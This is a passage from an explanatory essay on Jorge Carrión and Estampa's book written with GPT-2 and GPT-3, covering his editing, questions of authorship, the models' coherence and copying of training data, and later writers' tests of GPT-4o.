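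Carrión and Estampa used both methods for the same book, and the GPT-3 part comes before the GPT-2 part, so moving from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mainly changed their method.

Training made Jorge Carrión Espejo tend towards Carrión's prose, whatever the prompt. A prompt could have had only a small effect of this kind on Davinci. The first version could process 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly a thousand words of Spanish, including the prompt and the reply. That would have left room for a page or two of Carrión's writing, far less than Estampa used to train GPT-2. The published accounts don't mention anyone giving Davinci a sample of his writing.

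Prompting did not require collecting texts or training a model. Carrión could change the subject or genre by typing a new line, which helps explain why Part 01 mixes genres while Part 02 is a single essay. Davinci was also more fluent than any model Estampa could have trained on their own computers.

That convenience also meant depending on OpenAI. Estampa can run the GPT-2 model unchanged for as long as they keep its files, but OpenAI switched off the original Davinci and its GPT-3 successors in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now rerun the prompts on the model that produced Part 01.

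## What did Carrión edit, and what did he and Estampa conclude about the models?

Carrión told students in Geneva that the book was an exercise in "co-writing" in which "they wrote and I edited", according to the Universidad de Ginebra transcript. La Voz reports that he selected, mixed and edited the texts after the writing session. "Mixed" suggests that he combined passages from different outputs, though the newspaper doesn't explain the word.

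### What he kept and what he corrected

Scholars quote the epilogue mainly on what Carrión left in the text. Yagmour Figuera reports that on page 128 he lists things he hadn't expected to find: English words, hallucinations, misplaced words, glitches and unintelligible writing. He kept them to show "that the system translates" in order to communicate with people.

Yagmour Figuera sees this as a refusal to treat errors as mere failures. He draws on Rosa Menkman, a theorist of glitches, who argues that a breakdown can make people look at how a technology works instead of taking it for granted. Saum-Pascual also values the errors that remain, but she writes that Carrión mostly polished the glitches and only chose not to remove them completely. Both accounts can be true if Carrión corrected many errors and left some in. Neither scholar gives an example of a corrected sentence or counts the errors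 that remain.

The difference matters because an editor who keeps a glitch does so partly to show it to readers. They can tell from it that the process could produce such an error, but not how often it did.

Readers would need the raw output to see how much text the models generated for each printed page, whether Carrión joined separate passages, and whether he corrected grammar. Without it, they can't check his judgement of the models either. If Estampa generated fifty versions of the essay in Part 02, printing the clearest pages would make GPT-2 seem better than it was, and printing the strangest would make it seem worse. Carrión told Marcuzzi that an unexpected phrase or metaphor had moved him during the work, so surprise may have influenced his choices.

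Another writer, Ana Arzoumanian, was clearer about how much she changed in a similar experiment, though her account is brief. She told La Voz that she gave GPT-2 some guidelines for an essay, corrected a little punctuation and sent the result to an editor without saying where it came from. He replied that it fascinated him and reminded him of the Polish novelist Witold Gombrowicz.

Correction also separates the book from the surrealist work it was modelled on. Breton's rule was to write without correcting. GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated text that way, but Carrión corrected it at the end of the process, which brought back the critical reading Breton had wanted to exclude.

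### Medium, assistant or author?

Carrión called the result an *ensayo*, meaning both "essay" and "rehearsal" or "trial" in Spanish. On page 42 he describes it as an open experiment that announces a later, closed staging as a book, and as an exercise in creative thinking with humans and non-humans. Elsewhere he calls the project a "gesture of liberation" from writing as people have understood it for almost three thousand years.

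Grande Rosales doubts that the printed volume stays open in this sense. She thinks the final editing blurs the process that made the experiment interesting, and that a fixed text loses the short-lived quality of performance art. She suggests software that would let readers take part. Something close to that already existed for another Spanish-language work, Salvador Elizondo's novel *Farabeuf*. Yagmour Figuera describes *Discronía de un instante* (2020), in which a program by Milton Läufer rearranges the novel each time somebody visits the site. Unlike Carrión's readers, who have no original to consult, Läufer's can compare his versions with Elizondo's text.

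Carrión described his role in two ways that don't fit together well. On page 41, which Cescut quotes, he says typewriters and word processors used to be writers' assistants, but "now we are the machine's assistants". He lends the machine his eyes, craft, intuition and reading, and accepts the consequences. In an interview with the Argentine magazine *Ñ*, quoted by García Recoaro, he says the book uses him "as a medium". He adds that nobody should read it as writing about the self, because everyone who uses WhatsApp, Google or Netflix lives among algorithms.

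Unlike a medium, who passes on whatever comes and isn't answerable for it, Carrión decided what to pass on and took responsibility for it. His claim that the book isn't about himself is also hard to apply to Part 02, since Estampa trained that model to write like him and the text carries his name.

"Assistant" is more accurate, but it still understates his control. The choice of training texts influenced the vocabulary and themes of Part 02 without determining any single sentence. In Part 01, his prompts set the subject and sometimes the genre, but when he asked for a text called "The Pixel Mirror", he didn't supply the idea of describing the mirror like a product. Selection could have had the largest effect, because an editor who reads a hundred passages and prints five can make the same model seem dull, funny or deranged.

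Yagmour Figuera borrows a theory from the American poet Kenneth Goldsmith that would count this as authorship. Goldsmith uses the term "uncreative writing" for work in which the author filters, selects and rearranges existing text. By that standard, Carrión is the author of the arrangement, even if he didn't write the sentences. He has a strong claim to the book's conception and composition, but his claim to the wording of Parts 01 and 02 depends on how heavily he revised them, which nobody outside the project knows.

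### "In their own language"

Carrión's harshest judgement, on page 130, is that GPT lacks "the ability or the talent or the capacity to develop ideas". He finds its sentences grammatically correct but without coherence, or without any "that we can decipher". Yagmour Figuera applies this judgement to the text generators of 2023 in general. Grande Rosales connects the remark about coherence with Part 02, and she is probably right, because Carrión discusses Jorge Carrión Espejo on the previous page. If so, he is judging a small retrained model, and his verdict is weaker evidence about GPT-3.

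At the end of his introduction, on page 47, Carrión seems to point the other way, saying that algorithms "already write better than we do", but in a language of their own that people can read only in a babbling or childish translation. He adds that artificial literature isn't possible yet, because the style of these systems seems "poor, disconnected, surrealist". He treats "surrealist" as a fault here, although the book pays homage to surrealism.

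The two judgements don't contradict each other, since one is about the Spanish on the page and the other is about what lies behind it, which is harder to identify. Yagmour Figuera supposes that the system writes in programming code and then translates it into a human language. But people wrote the code that runs GPT-2, and it stays the same whatever text comes out. The part that changes is a long series of calculations, which ends in a score for each possible next token, not a finished text in another language that needs translating.

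Yagmour Figuera also cites the philosopher Yuk Hui, who argues that machines may have their own kind of meaning and that measuring it by human language is a mistake. Even if Hui is right, a different kind of meaning doesn't make the writing better. Somebody has to be able to read both texts to judge one better than the other, and by Carrión's own account nobody can read the algorithms' version, so his claim is best taken as a provocation.

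The errors he kept don't support it either. GPT-3's mostly English training data can explain the English words in a Spanish text. The phrase "that we can decipher" leaves room for a hidden coherence in Part 02, but a small model, random sampling and a strong repetition penalty are enough to explain why an essay would be incoherent.

### Did the models copy?

Carrión's claim that GPT-2 and GPT-3 write "without plagiarising even a phrase from the internet" is wrong, and not only about stock phrases. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2020) had shown this for GPT-2 more than two years before the book came out. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, they generated 600,000 samples with the model, used statistical tests to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised, and found that 604 of these reproduced training text word for word. The copied text included news, software licences and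 people's contact details, and some of it appeared in only one training document.

That is about a third of the samples they checked, but they had selected the most suspicious ones, so it isn't GPT-2's normal rate of copying. Their result refutes Carrión's general statement about the models, but it doesn't show that any passage in his book is copied.

Carlini and colleagues later found, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text appeared more often in training, and when the prompt contains more of the original. For Part 01, Davinci's size increased the risk of reproducing training text, while short prompts with newly invented titles reduced it.

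In Part 02, Jorge Carrión Espejo was more likely to repeat sentences from Carrión's books or his library than from a random web page, because fine-tuning usually takes a model through the same small collection several times. Copying from Carrión's own books would be harmless, but the library would be a more awkward source, since Grande Rosales says it included works by his friends. The repetition penalty probably made long copies less likely, because any long passage reuses common words. Carrión searched his books for the origin of one word, "Visions". Estampa could run the same search for every sentence in Part 02, but the published accounts don't mention such a check.

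Newer models also memorise text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. Soon after his book with Estampa appeared, Carrión became more demanding about the source texts, writing in *Scenarios of the Imminent Future* that language models depend on texts written by humanity and that companies must return the profits to "the creators of words".

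### Estampa's case for small models

Estampa made their clearest statements about the quality of generated text in 2024, when discussing *The Infinite Talk*, their installation at the CCCB. In the CCCB's *Reflex Actions*, they describe the output of large commercial tools as "generic and often clichéd". They accept that the latest version of GPT would beat their small network in coherence, but think theirs would "perhaps win" in unusual ideas. On its page about the installation, the CCCB writes that small models force unlikely combinations and that new ideas appear "if we are lucky".

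This reverses the usual ranking of GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 is clearly better at fluency, as Cescut's review holds, but GPT-2 might rank first for surprise. Two readers of the book lean towards GPT-2. Saum-Pascual found the GPT-3 part the least interesting. Grande Rosales calls the GPT-2 part the most experimental and says its distorted diction produced some lucky finds, although she regards the rest as an amusement without coherence.

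Their preferences only weakly support Estampa's argument. The two parts differ in model size, but also in training, prompts, generation settings and possibly the amount of editing. A fair comparison would need unedited answers from both models to the same prompts. Surprising text is also easy to produce, since a program that picked words at random would produce plenty of it. Estampa's argument depends on small models producing combinations worth keeping, which somebody then has to find.

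Estampa had another reason to prefer a small model. When its imitation is imperfect, "the seams" show, and people start to ask how the network produced the text. Carrión kept errors for a similar purpose, but he presented them as signs of translation from a machine's language. Estampa's explanation, that errors reveal a statistical imitation of the training data, fits better with how the models work.

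### How the verdicts have aged

Carrión expected his judgements to become outdated quickly. He writes on page 41 that GPT-4 or GPT-5 might produce texts indistinguishable from human ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month he launched the book in Buenos Aires, and a week later he wrote that it could already "write with literary style".

In the Marcuzzi interview, also from that March, he still said that algorithms could not connect distant subjects. He gave the example of his article about a refereeing scandal at FC Barcelona. An algorithm could have written the first half, he said, but it could not have moved from the scandal to a different crisis, that a match lasts ninety minutes and people can now concentrate for only a few seconds. He also said algorithms lacked humour, irony and the ability to have fun. He expected them to match human writers first in academic essays, bestsellers,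 Instagram poetry and self-help, where he saw formulas repeated with small variations.

Carrión then wrote ten predictions about AI and publishing for *Scenarios of the Imminent Future* and asked GPT-4 for ten of its own. He told the Geneva students that it came up with seven of his, but the overlap looks smaller in the article, which prints both lists. About five of GPT-4's points have a clear counterpart in his text (mass production, help with plots, personalised books, automatic descriptions and questions of copyright), and a few others match loosely. GPT-4's list omits his more specific ideas, which are literary translation, new books by dead authors, cloned voices and separate markets for human and machine writing. This agrees with what he also said in Geneva, that GPT-4 had the ideas but didn't develop them as he had. It also fits the CCCB's remark that large models "mimic the average".

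Saum-Pascual tried one of the genres on Carrión's list in 2025, when she used ChatGPT to help write her academic article about the book. She asked it to summarise paragraphs, suggest transitions and turn notes into prose in her style. It added a work by Pablo Katchadjian, which she hadn't mentioned, to a paragraph meant to cover two other authors. It also misrepresented the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, and she thought this was because it simplified him and avoided repetition. She eventually stopped using it as a co-writer.

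The errors had changed since GPT-2. In Carrión's book, she could still tell the human style from the machine's, though she thought they were rather close. ChatGPT's account of Stiegler was wrong but "sounded like a confident human" who had understood him. So by 2025 Carrión was roughly right about the style of academic prose, but an expert still needed to check the content. It isn't certain which model she used, because she names GPT-4-turbo in her article, relying partly on the chatbot's description of itself, and GPT-4o in her closing declaration.

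In *Del machine learning al aprendizaje de taller literario*, Amores (2026) tested GPT-4o on fiction. He asked it for a story of up to 800 words about a journey that permanently changes its main character, then responded like a teacher in a writing workshop. Over four rounds, he made 29 specific corrections based on John Gardner's manual *The Art of Fiction*.

In the first version, a woman named Clara takes a train without knowing where it goes. An old man gives her a compass that will lead her to the place she needs to find, and on a lake she realises that her real journey is an inner one. Amores objected to the clichés, the crude symbol and the habit of explaining every feeling. In the fifth version, a silent passenger shows her a book of strange maps and leaves behind a pen, and she begins to write again. Amores found the story much improved, though not of great literary quality. After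 several attempts, GPT-4o still couldn't explain convincingly why the map affects her so deeply.

He attributes the weakness to a basic conflict between language models, which choose probable words, and literature, which depends on unusual ones. Part 02 of Carrión's book counts against this explanation, because GPT-2 easily produced unusual sequences but lacked coherence. A word's probability also depends on the text before it, so an instruction can make an unusual word likely. Amores's own corrections worked this way when they removed clichés.

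His evidence is limited to one story, and he both wrote the corrections and judged the result. But he put all the prompts and versions online, so readers can see what he contributed. He asked for more emphasis on Clara's abandoned ambition to be a writer, which became the centre of the story. Unlike Carrión, he gave instructions and left the rewriting to the model.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models of late 2026 are several generations newer. So Saum-Pascual's difficulties and Amores's results don't show what current models can write, and Carrión's sentence about the inability to develop ideas should apply only to the models he used.

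By December 2023, Carrión thought GPT-4 could compose a text better than 90 per cent of Spaniards, and he recommended such tools for writer's block. But he told the students in Geneva that he didn't expect to write with AI for the time being. He said he writes articles quickly, enjoys writing them and doesn't like editing.
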